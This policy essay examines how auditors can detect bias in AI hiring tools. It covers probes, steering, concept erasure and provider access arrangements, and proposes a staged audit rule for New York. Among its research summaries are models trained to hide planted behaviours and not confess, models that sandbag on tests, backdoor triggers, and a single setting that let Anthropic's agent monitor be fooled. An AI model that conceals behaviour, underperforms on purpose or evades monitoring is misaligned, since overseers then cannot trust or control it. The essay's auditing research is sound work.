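Suppose a hiring model has four activations just before its last step. The first, $h_1$, reflects experience. The other three are each 1 if the résumé mentions a women's chess club and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

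$$\text{score} = 50 + 10\,h_1 - 10\max(h_2, h_3).$$

A successful probe can point to information the model doesn't use. For example, a probe can read the club perfectly from $h_4$, which has no effect on the score. An intervention can also miss information the model does use. If an auditor sets only $h_2$ to zero, the score doesn't change, because $h_3$ still triggers the penalty. The score rises by 10 points only when the auditor sets both to zero.

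*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, recommends using probes to check whether a model encodes sensitive information and to suggest what to test next, but not to claim that the model uses that information. A flexible probe can also find patterns in noise, so researchers often train a second probe on random labels for comparison. If the first probe is right 90% of the time and the second is right 85% of the time, the first result is weak evidence about the model.

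Sometimes an auditor only needs to know that a model contains certain information. Barez and colleagues describe a model with a planted trigger that switched it to harmful behavior. A simple probe could distinguish triggered inputs from normal ones almost perfectly. An auditor might be able to use a similar probe to detect when a hiring model is distinguishing test applications from real ones.

Showing that a model uses information takes an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test that removes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's behavior changes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the argument into four steps. For hiring, they would be:

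1. The model represents the applicant's sex.
2. Removing that information changes its decisions.
3. Removing the same amount of random information changes them less.
4. Putting the information back restores the original decisions.

Without the third step, the auditor may only have shown that a damaged model decides differently.

### Pushing a model further than any applicant would

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of fictitious mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 favoring the white name and 10 the Black name.

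The researchers then calculated the average difference in activations between the two versions at each layer, and added multiples of it to the model's activations as it processed 32 approved applications with white names. Adding 40 times the difference at layers 18 to 24 of the model's 48 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair outputs can hide a bias that can still change decisions.

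Swapping the name moves the activations by about the average difference, and the paired test showed that this rarely changes a decision. The smallest push in the steering experiment was five times the average difference. At layer 24, that difference is only about 1% of the size of the activations, so the largest push was about 40% of their size. The experiment is good evidence that a much stronger racial signal could change the model's decisions, but it does not show whether any real application would produce one.

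As a control, the researchers built vectors from pairs of names within the same racial group. These changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the effect doesn't come merely from swapping names. But these vectors were also much shorter, so the same multiplier gave a weaker push. A random direction scaled to the same length would also have been a useful control.

The results also depended on the layer. The difference between the two groups of names kept growing until the second-to-last layer, yet adding it back in the early or late layers hardly changed any decisions. When the researchers added ten times the layer 46 vector at layer 24, every approval was reversed. They take this as evidence that the late signal is more than noise. It probably is, but the later vectors are also much longer, so a smaller multiplier can still produce a larger change in the model's activations.

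The results also varied by model. Steering worked best on approved applications with white names in Gemma-3 and on approved applications with Black names in Qwen2.5 14B.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including ones based on average differences, produce activations unlike those from real inputs. This is harmless if the rest of the model ignores the difference, but it can be seriously misleading if the difference switches on a part of the model that real inputs never reach.

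For example, let $g$ measure how strongly a résumé suggests that the applicant is a woman. Suppose $g$ ranges from −3 to 3 among real applicants, and the model's score is

$$60 - 20\max(0,\; g-10).$$

Every real applicant scores 60, regardless of sex. An auditor who sets $g$ to 12 sees the score fall to 20 and reports a severe bias against women.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) argues that it is not a problem if parts of a network affect the output only during an intervention. That may be reasonable when studying how a network is built, but an auditor has to explain decisions about actual applicants.

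An auditor can at least check whether general disruption explains an intervention's effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares altered activations with the natural variation across 3,000 trials. The interventions disturbed the activations about equally at two neighboring positions in the text but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption couldn't explain the result. A hiring audit could include the same comparison, using real résumés to measure the natural range.

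### What does a "race direction" measure?

Cyberey and colleagues built the race vector for their steering audit from sentences in African American and mainstream white English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses a similar contrast and calls the result a "dialect direction". Either name could be right, because the calculation only measures how two sets of texts differ.

Models can respond quite differently to dialect than to names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that when dialect instead of a name signaled the writer's race, ratings of Black writers fell on nearly every measure. All 19 models rated writers of African American English as less hireable, and the gap was statistically significant in 14.

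In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026), models that read African American English inferred that the speaker was working-class and had little formal education. Claude Haiku also gave these speakers names like Deshawn and Jamal. But dialect made little difference when the models had to choose between two jobs for the speaker, so these associations didn't necessarily affect the choice. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) lists model components that are associated with Black people and also promote place names such as "Mississippi", "Jamaica" and "Haiti".

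If shifting a model's activations along a direction built from dialect lowers an applicant's score, the model could be reacting to race, dialect, education or region. An employer could argue that its tool only penalizes informal writing. Such a penalty could still cause a disparate impact, but it would be weaker evidence of disparate treatment by race. Most résumés are in formal English, so real applicants may differ very little along this direction. An auditor could test whether the direction represents race specifically by measuring it in texts that vary in formality or class but not in race.

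### What removal leaves behind

Removing a direction can fail to remove the information. Suppose a pair of activations is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for men and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for women, with each sex's two values equally common. The average is (0, 0) for both sexes, so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 for men and −1 for women, so it reveals the applicant's sex. A language model can easily learn such combinations.

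*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) points out that methods that remove only linear information about gender or race leave it recoverable by more flexible classifiers. The paper introduces a method meant to remove nonlinear information too, and tests it on biographies of people in 28 professions. With this method applied to activations from BERT, an older model, a new classifier could guess gender only about 56% of the time, roughly chance. Another classifier could still identify the person's profession about 74% of the time. At the same level of removal, the leading earlier method left profession identifiable only 56% to 61% of the time.

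Those earlier figures show the opposite danger of removing too much. Because gender and profession are related, deleting everything associated with gender can also delete information about the job. If an applicant's score changes afterwards, the reason may just be that the model has lost information about the applicant's qualifications. Something like this may explain why Gemma-3 12B accepted so many more applicants after Karvonen and Marks's edit.

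### Did internal bias predict hiring decisions?

Fuentes and Mueller's August 2026 study of occupational bias is the most direct attempt to compare a model's internal representation of an applicant with its decision. They used the expertise direction described earlier to study three small open models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B).

In Fuentes and Mueller's first test, models answered 100 questions for each of 20 professions, such as how to write a first pull request. Users mentioned their race, sex, income or another attribute, and sometimes their occupation. Fuentes and Mueller measured the user's apparent expertise from the model's activations, and how difficult the answer was to read. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with expertise generally made the answers harder to read, so that direction affected the output.

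The internal scores varied with users' race. Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users. But the difficulty of the answers varied with income and hardly at all with race or sex, so the internal differences by race and sex poorly predicted how difficult users' answers would be. When users also stated a relevant occupation, the internal differences usually shrank, except in Gemma-2-9B, where they often grew.

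According to the paper's main text, the internal signals in the hiring test differed between groups, although the hiring rates did not. But according to the appendix, which compares Black and white men and women, neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly.

| Model | Hiring rates of the four groups | Average expertise scores of the four groups | Average expertise score, rejected / hired |
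| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47–50% | 34.91–35.07 | 34.84 / 35.07 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77–80% | 67.01–67.28 | 67.09 / 67.46 |
| Llama-3-8B | About 95% | 0.163–0.167 | 0.17 / 0.16 |

The appendix is more reliable here because it contains the figures. The hiring test therefore isn't an example of a model making fair decisions despite internal bias, and it can't show whether such a bias would predict unfair decisions. The differences found in the first test may not have reappeared because résumés always describe the applicant's experience.

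The study also shows that a vector's name is weak evidence of what the vector represents. Fuentes and Mueller built other vectors for traits like collaboration and adaptability. Adding the collaboration vector raised Llama's hiring rate from 95.3% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 85.4%. The adaptability vector had a similar effect, and many of the vectors pointed in similar directions. So when an "expertise" vector changes a decision, it may do so by altering a more general representation of a good candidate.

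### Auditors with and without internals

Researchers can test whether internal access helps auditors by planting a behavior in a model and asking an auditor to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made 10 guesses about the behavior. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, and repeated the test 16 times for each model and set of tools.

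With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best output-only tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. These tools used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, such as ones designed to make the audited model continue a piece of text or write the user's next message.

Tools that used internals gave mixed results. The table shows the average effect of adding one of five such tools to ordinary chat.

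| How the researchers planted the behavior | How they trained the model to hide it | Change in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents describing the behavior | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Conversations showing the behavior | Examples of not confessing | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behavior | Also penalizing confessions | −3.5 points |
| Conversations showing the behavior | Also penalizing confessions | −3.8 points |

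One internal tool, with an overall success rate of 22.3%, pulled these averages down. It steered models toward honesty, which made them report faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on the false leads. Other internal tools sometimes helped a lot. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to label, raised the success rate for one behavior from 1 of 16 runs to 8. But two of the output-only tools found the same behavior in 15 runs.

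In the planted behavior most like hiring discrimination, a model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the internal tools helped. In the versions with weaker concealment training, an output-only tool that made the model write the user's messages found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how it was planted. An auditor would need unusually free query access to use this tool, since a hiring tool normally accepts only résumés and job criteria.

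Testing internal tools on behaviors that researchers planted in a model may make the tools look better than they would in a real audit. The narrow training used to plant a behavior tends to leave unusual traces in the model's activations, and a tool can detect those traces without being able to explain an ordinary decision. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied behaviors that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

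In one experiment, AI auditors received a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, then predicted whether the change would alter the model's behavior. Some auditors could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the main models studied or for any of the three families of AI auditor. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behavior.

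This test didn't let auditors alter the model's activations, so it isn't evidence against steering audits like the one by Cyberey and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues excluded such interventions because altering activations would come close to running the experiment whose result the auditor was supposed to predict. A hiring auditor with query access can run that experiment as a paired test.

Supporters of internal tools often reply that the tools can suggest hypotheses for auditors to test. This is sensible and could help auditors find factors that nobody thinks to list. But Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which such a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behavior, and found that an AI model could guess each cause from a description of the behavior alone.

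Output-only tools also have limits. In an earlier exercise, auditors looked for deceptive models, which deliberately underperformed on tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, output-only access wasn't enough to identify them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the report on that exercise, describes several promising internal methods, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were deceptive.

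### What would a regulator need?

A regulator would need three things to penalize an employer based on internal measurements: a known error rate, evidence that different auditors reach the same conclusion, and a threshold with legal meaning. None of the studies here provides all three for hiring.

| Requirement | Output-only audits | Internal-access audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known error rate | Auditors can calculate the chance of a false alarm from random variation, though not from missing data or bad test résumés | Success rates exist for planted behaviors in chatbots, but not for hiring bias |
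| Agreement between auditors | The same records give the same impact ratios; paired tests vary with the prompt and the edits | Results vary with the layer, the source texts and the tool |
| Legal threshold | The four-fifths rule for impact ratios, now under attack; no agreed number for paired tests | None |

Every model in Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison had a planted behavior, so their success rates don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hiring tools use a hidden factor, and an audit catches half of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 50 tools that use a hidden factor and 45 that don't, so nearly half the flags would be wrong. The exercise on deliberate underperformance had only ten models and one team of auditors, too few to give a reliable rate either.

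Different methods can also give conflicting results within a single study. Tripathy and Buckmann could reverse almost all the approvals by steering the model, but they found no feature associated with race when they searched four of its layers with sparse autoencoders. They suggest that the model spreads the information over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small. An auditor who had used only the autoencoders might have reported that the model didn't represent race. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report whether a probe's results hold up across repeated training runs and different splits of the data, which would be a reasonable minimum for a hiring audit.

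A regulator could measure fairly directly how often auditors err and how often they agree. It could commission hiring tools built on open models, plant known biases in some, and give them all to several auditing firms without revealing which ones had been altered. Each firm would test every tool twice, first without access to its internals and then with it. The comparison would show how many more biased tools the firms caught with internal access, how many more unbiased ones they wrongly flagged, and how often they agreed with each other. The test should include weak biases and biases learned from ordinary training data, because obvious planted ones could make any method look good.

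Experiments can't settle whether a model breaks the law when its internal calculations respond to sex but no applicant's result changes. Claims of disparate impact or disparate treatment normally require that applicants were disadvantaged. Unless lawmakers separately prohibit the use of such models, an internal measurement would mainly be useful as a reason to look for affected applicants.

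## What access to a general-purpose model could be required

An employer that must get a bias audit usually can't give the auditor access to a general-purpose model's internals, because it has neither the weights nor a contract with the model's provider. If New York City required employers to supply model internals, many could comply only by giving up their hiring tools.

A rule would therefore have to reach the provider. A city could do this indirectly, by letting employers use a hiring tool only if the vendor's contract requires the provider to help auditors in specified ways. A provider could still refuse, but the vendor would then need another company's model to keep its New York customers. A state could also put the duty on the provider itself. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large AI developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on catastrophic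 risk, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits wouldn't cover hiring bias.

### How the vendor runs the model

Access is easiest if the vendor runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. An auditor can download the same file without the provider's agreement, and needs only the vendor's prompt, code and settings to reproduce the tool. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card, and a model with 70 billion takes up 140 gigabytes, which needs several. All the steering experiments described earlier used open models with 70 billion weights or fewer, so auditors could start from existing methods.

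If the vendor uses an open-weight model, the auditor has to check that the vendor's version matches the downloaded copy, because vendors may compress a model to save money or train it further. One check is to run 200 résumés through both the downloaded copy and the vendor's tool and compare the probability of each answer. With open weights, the auditor can also rerun an old rejection if someone kept the vendor's prompt and code.

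When a hiring tool uses a closed model over the internet, as Greenhouse's and Pinpoint's do, only the model's provider can read the activations. The vendor can let an auditor submit applications through its account and see the answers, and sometimes the probability of each possible answer. An auditor would learn little about the tool's internals by testing an open model as a stand-in, because models can differ in their preferences. Gao and colleagues found such differences even between successive models from one company.

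A vendor may also have fine-tuned the closed model, or trained it further on the vendor's own examples, such as résumés with scores from experienced recruiters. Typically the vendor uploads the examples, and the provider does the training and keeps the new weights. The auditor still can't see activations, but can compare the model before and after fine-tuning. If swapping names produces a score gap of 0.5 points in the original model and 5 points in the fine-tuned one, the preference probably came from the vendor's examples. There may be only a few thousand examples, so an auditor could search them in a way that is impossible with the provider's training data.

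Internal tests might also work better on fine-tuned models, if a vendor's narrow training leaves the same kind of traces as planted behaviors do.

### What each kind of access costs and exposes

| Form of access | What an auditor can do | Who bears most of the cost | What could leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights | Any test, including steering | Auditor | Nothing new about the model |
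| Interface to selected activations | Look for a signal of sex or race, and change it if the interface allows | Provider, which has to build and guard the interface | Login details, or activations in bulk |
| Tests the provider runs | Whatever the auditor specifies in advance | Provider | Very little, though the provider sees the test |
| Work on the provider's premises | Question staff and follow up surprises | Both | Whatever the auditor sees or overhears |
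| Secure computation | Run code on the provider's machines and take away approved results | Provider | Details hidden in the results |

An interface to activations is risky because it has to work over the internet. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker who got into it might be able to copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert a hidden backdoor. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, reported that in March attackers stole a key to its account for running public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it considered both incidents near misses. Many hiring auditors are small consultancies that have never had to guard anything as valuable as a provider's weights.

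The amount of data an auditor takes away also matters. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each with 8,000 activations for every word. A 1,000-word résumé would produce 480 million activations, or about a gigabyte. But a steering test on 500 résumés at 11 settings needs only 5,500 probabilities, one for each run. An auditor could learn everything the test is designed to measure from those probabilities, without receiving any activations.

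If the provider ran the test, the auditor would supply the résumés, the texts for building the steering vector, the rule for choosing a layer and the number of random directions to use as a control. The provider would run the computation and return the results. Charnock and colleagues mention a similar starting point for testing models during training, in which developers first run tests written by evaluators and later allow more direct inspection.

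The provider could, however, return false numbers. An auditor can catch some kinds of cheating by including the same résumé several times under different labels, and by comparing the provider's figures for unaltered résumés with those from the vendor's tool. A mismatch would suggest that the provider had tested a different model. Neither check would expose a provider that ran every test correctly but reported smaller steering effects than it found. An independent party would have to run the computation or watch it being run to detect that.

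The auditor could do this at the provider's offices, where physical controls replace some of the digital ones. Courts already use this arrangement for source code. In patent cases in the Northern District of California, the federal court hearing Mobley v. Workday, experts read the code on secured computers at the offices of the owner's lawyers. They can't take copies away, and the owner logs every inspection. European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room and read-only access to a bank's systems.

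Secure computation would achieve much the same thing remotely. The auditor sends code to a closed-off environment on the provider's machines, and the provider checks the results before releasing them. Researchers already study confidential health records in similar environments that screen results. The screening needs limits, because otherwise the provider could block embarrassing results. A rule could let the provider withhold raw activations and weights but require it to release the slopes, the controls and the number of résumés tested.

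Of these arrangements, only published weights let an unrelated researcher repeat the test. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made this point in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Without them, a regulator could partly make up for the lack of independent replication by giving a second auditor the same access when someone disputes a result.

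### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices to study whether models deceive people, evade controls or become dangerous when companies use them internally. The evaluators are not checking for hiring bias, but their agreements with the companies are the nearest working examples of how a provider of closed models might admit an auditor.

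METR did the first such assessment at Anthropic in March, when one person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system mislabel an agent's activity, so the activity would probably go unmonitored. METR thought this would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for working on site. That argument is less relevant to a résumé screener, because an auditor can test its behavior through the vendor's account.

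Anthropic then gave METR a longer-term role. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI followed in November with arrangements for the four organizations listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares three of these arrangements. METR's terms at Anthropic come from EconoTimes' account, Transluce's from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research's from Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

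| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's AI systems | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A few models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
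| Redaction | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Two reports; facts from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

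Transluce's staff will be at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessment, and the people Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

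Goodfire's work is technically the closest to an internal-access audit, because its researchers will analyze model internals to look for problems in training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That may be useful to OpenAI, but a regulator would need an auditor who reports to someone else.

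OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators employee-level access, but Transluce writes that its own access isn't comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's program falls far short of the promise. The program is also voluntary, so OpenAI can offer less next time. A hiring rule would need to list the required access in advance.

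### What redaction and staffing looked like in practice

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how redaction can work in practice. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

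A hiring audit should run into this problem less often. METR was studying how fast Anthropic's research is moving, which competitors would want to know in detail. They would learn almost nothing from a finding that a model's chance of advancing an applicant falls by 4 points when an auditor strengthens the feminine signal. The results also concern a model that the provider already sells, so a ban on discussing internal-only models would rarely restrict what an auditor could report.

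Staff time gives a rough idea of the cost. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, or about 100 person-weeks if all six worked full time. If a person-week costs $5,000, the evaluators' time alone cost around $140,000 for the first assessment and $500,000 for the second.

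An internal test of one résumé screener should cost much less, because it would address one narrow question. Once there is a standard procedure, it might take an auditor and a provider's engineer two weeks each, which would cost $20,000 at the same rate. These figures are a guess, because nobody has tried such a test on a commercial hiring tool. Either way, hundreds of employers couldn't rely on nonprofits to do the work for free.

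Regulators could sensibly decide who needs permanent examiners the way bank supervisors do. The US agency that supervises national banks keeps staff continuously on site only at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. By the same logic, a provider's most powerful models may justify keeping evaluators permanently on site, but a résumé screener that runs on one of them justifies a visit at most.

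### A staged requirement for one résumé screener

Suppose 500 employers in New York use the same résumé screener, which runs on a closed model, and each employer writes its own criteria. A rule could set out four stages of auditing, and most tools would never reach the last one.

1. **Outcomes.** Each year, every employer gives the auditor the tool's result for every applicant, including those of unknown race or sex, along with the position and the cutoff. The auditor calculates impact ratios for each position with enough applicants and reports which gaps could be due to chance.
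2. **Paired tests.** The auditor submits pairs of applications through the vendor's live system, using employers' real criteria, company descriptions and cutoffs. The pairs vary sex, race, age and any attributes that an automated search suggests. The auditor submits the two versions separately.
3. **Documentation.** The vendor supplies its prompt, code, record of changes and any examples it used for fine-tuning. The provider supplies its own bias tests and states whether training ever rewarded or penalized what the model wrote in its reasoning.
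4. **Internal tests.** If a stated trigger occurs, the provider runs a steering test to the auditor's specification. The auditor may watch it on site or run it in a secure environment.

The stages overlap a little, since the auditor should ideally read the prompt and code before designing the paired tests.

**The trigger.** A low impact ratio by itself would be a poor trigger. In the pymetrics records, about one position in ten had adverse impact against Black applicants, so a popular tool would almost always set it off. A confirmed gap in a paired test isn't a good trigger either. It already shows that an attribute changes decisions, so the vendor should fix the tool or the employer should stop using it, and nobody needs to look at activations first. (The provider might still offer an internal test to help find the fault.) Internal tests make more sense when output tests leave something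 unexplained, which suggests two triggers:

- A position has adverse impact even among applicants who meet the same criteria, and neither the paired tests nor the documentation reveals why.
- The tool's answers during the audit differ from its recorded answers to the same applications by more than ordinary reruns do. The vendor may have changed something, or the tool may be treating tests differently.

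To see how the first trigger would work, suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for an analyst's job. The tool advances 160 of the men (40%) and 84 of the women (28%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.70. A gap this large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tries. The auditor then separates applicants who meet all the listed criteria from those who don't.

| Applicants | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio for women |
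| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meet all criteria | 140 of 200 (70%) | 66 of 120 (55%) | 0.79 |
| Miss at least one | 20 of 200 (10%) | 18 of 180 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 160 of 400 (40%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 0.70 |

Part of the overall gap comes from the criteria, which 50% of the men meet but only 40% of the women. The employer might have to justify those criteria, but the auditor can see what they are. The 15-point gap among fully qualified applicants is harder to explain. It is about 2.7 standard deviations from zero, so it probably isn't due to chance.

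Next, the auditor submits 4,000 pairs that differ in name and pronouns. The decision changes in 200 of them, 104 in favor of the man and 96 in favor of the woman, a difference well within chance. But the vendor's code deletes names and pronouns, so this test couldn't have found anything. The auditor then tests women's colleges and clubs and again finds nothing. The documentation contains nothing relevant, and the trigger is met.

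The provider now runs the steering test on 500 real résumés. Suppose the chance of advancing falls by 4 points for each unit of feminine signal, while steering along random directions of the same length never changes it by more than 1 point. This suggests that the model infers sex, or something closely associated with it, from the remaining text and uses it in its decisions. The auditor sorts the résumés by the strength of the signal, reads the ones at the feminine end, and finds that many mention returning to work after a break. In a new paired test that adds and removes that phrase, the decision changes against the applicant with the break 6 points more often than it changes in their favor.

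The vendor can fix a fault like that, and a court can understand it. The regulator could then base any penalty on the final paired test and the applicants the fault affected. It shouldn't penalize anyone because of the slope alone, since nobody knows the error rate of such tests in hiring. If the slope had been no larger than the random ones, the gap would have stayed unexplained, and the employer would still have had to justify using the tool.

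**The version tested.** The audit should identify the exact version of the model, the prompt and the code. Some vendors might request a provider's latest model, so the rule would have to make them request a fixed version instead. The provider would also have to keep that version long enough for auditors to rerun disputed decisions, for instance three years, to match Colorado's rule on records. Even a model with a trillion weights takes up only about 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Keeping it ready to answer customers is expensive, but an auditor could wait a few days for the provider to load it.

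A new model, prompt or cutoff should require fresh paired tests within 30 days. Charnock and colleagues point out that reviews triggered by events depend on the developer to report the event, because outsiders often can't see it. A vendor could check for unannounced changes by rerunning the same 1,000 stored applications every month. If reruns normally change about 30 decisions and one month's rerun changes 90, something has changed, and the auditor should repeat the paired tests. The normal rate has to be measured on the tool being audited, because some tools are much more erratic than others.

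**The auditor's independence.** New York already requires auditors to be independent of the vendor and the employer, and the rule would have to require independence from the provider too. It would help if the city assigned auditors from an approved pool and paid them from fees on vendors, so that vendors couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Providers could object to a named person on security grounds, but the city would decide. Bank supervision offers a precedent for cooling-off periods. Certain senior US examiners can't accept paid work from a bank they supervised until one year after leaving their agency. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also include cooling-off periods, along with conflict disclosures.

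The public summary should name the model and its version, and give the impact ratios for each position and the gaps in the paired tests with their margins of error. If there was an internal test, the summary should also report what triggered it, the slope and the results for random directions. Auditors should list any access they requested and didn't get, as Transluce plans to do, and state whether redactions affected a conclusion. The prompt and the model's technical details can stay confidential. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That's reasonable for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But delaying a report of hiring bias protects only the companies, so 30 days to correct factual errors should be enough.

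### Objections from employers, providers and applicants

Small employers would object to an audit requirement, because a firm that hires two people a year won't have enough applicants for a meaningful impact ratio and can't pay an auditor to test its criteria. Both problems are manageable if the vendor is responsible for the audit. The auditor could combine small employers' results for the same occupation and label them as combined. It could also run paired tests on a random sample of employers' criteria, plus any that look unusual. At the upper end of Arcuschin and colleagues' estimates, testing all 500 employers' criteria would cost about $175,000 in fees to the provider, but testing 30 would cost about $10,500. If the whole audit cost $150,000 including staff time, each of the 500 employers would pay $300 a year.

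A vendor with only five customers, though, would have to charge each $30,000 unless its audit was much smaller. The rule could therefore push employers toward a few large vendors, making it more likely that the same model rejects an applicant everywhere. Exempting small vendors would be simple but would leave the applicants they screen unprotected. A better compromise might be to scale the number of paired tests to the number of people a tool screens and accept wider margins of error for tools that screen few people.

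A stronger objection than secrecy is that providers didn't write the vendor's prompt or choose to sell a hiring tool, and may get very little of their revenue from hiring. A provider could respond to the rule by banning hiring uses in its terms of service. Some vendors would then switch to open-weight models, which are easier to audit, but others might quietly keep using the closed model. Limiting providers' duties makes a ban less likely. Under the staged rule, a provider would only have to keep old versions, answer some questions about training and occasionally run a test that doesn't reveal its weights.

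Providers would also worry that plaintiffs could use the results. In another field, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A legislature could protect technical details from disclosure, but it would be hard to justify hiding a finding that a tool had rejected people because of their sex.

Providers might also agree to give access. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, as it describes in *strengthening safety with external testing*. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information than in earlier evaluations. Anthropic also plans to suggest ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators and protect their independence, by December 15 according to EconoTimes. But these companies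 chose to take part in work on risks they regard as important, and they may be less willing to give access for a city's hiring audits.

Applicants' advocates would probably call the scheme too slow, because people keep missing out on jobs while the auditor works through the stages. The rule could set a deadline of 90 days from the first finding of unexplained adverse impact. Until then, it could require a person to read every application that the tool would reject for that position. If a provider refused to run the test, the employer would have to stop using the tool for that position when the deadline passed. Once the auditor found the cause, the vendor could rescore past applications with the factor removed, and the employer could contact those who would have advanced.

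They could also object that the first trigger depends on knowing applicants' race and sex, which many applicants don't state. The trigger would miss harm to groups that nobody counts, as well as any factor that helps as many women as it hurts. A steering test might miss these too, because someone has to choose what the vector represents.

One remedy is random checks. Each year the city could pick five tools, whether or not anything had triggered a test, and have two auditors run internal tests on each tool without seeing each other's results. Unannounced inspections are common in food safety and drug manufacturing, partly because companies can't prepare for them. A provider might need some notice to arrange secure access, but it wouldn't need to know which tool the auditors had chosen until they arrived. If the auditors often disagreed, or often flagged tools in which careful paired tests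 then found nothing, the city would have a reason to drop the fourth stage.
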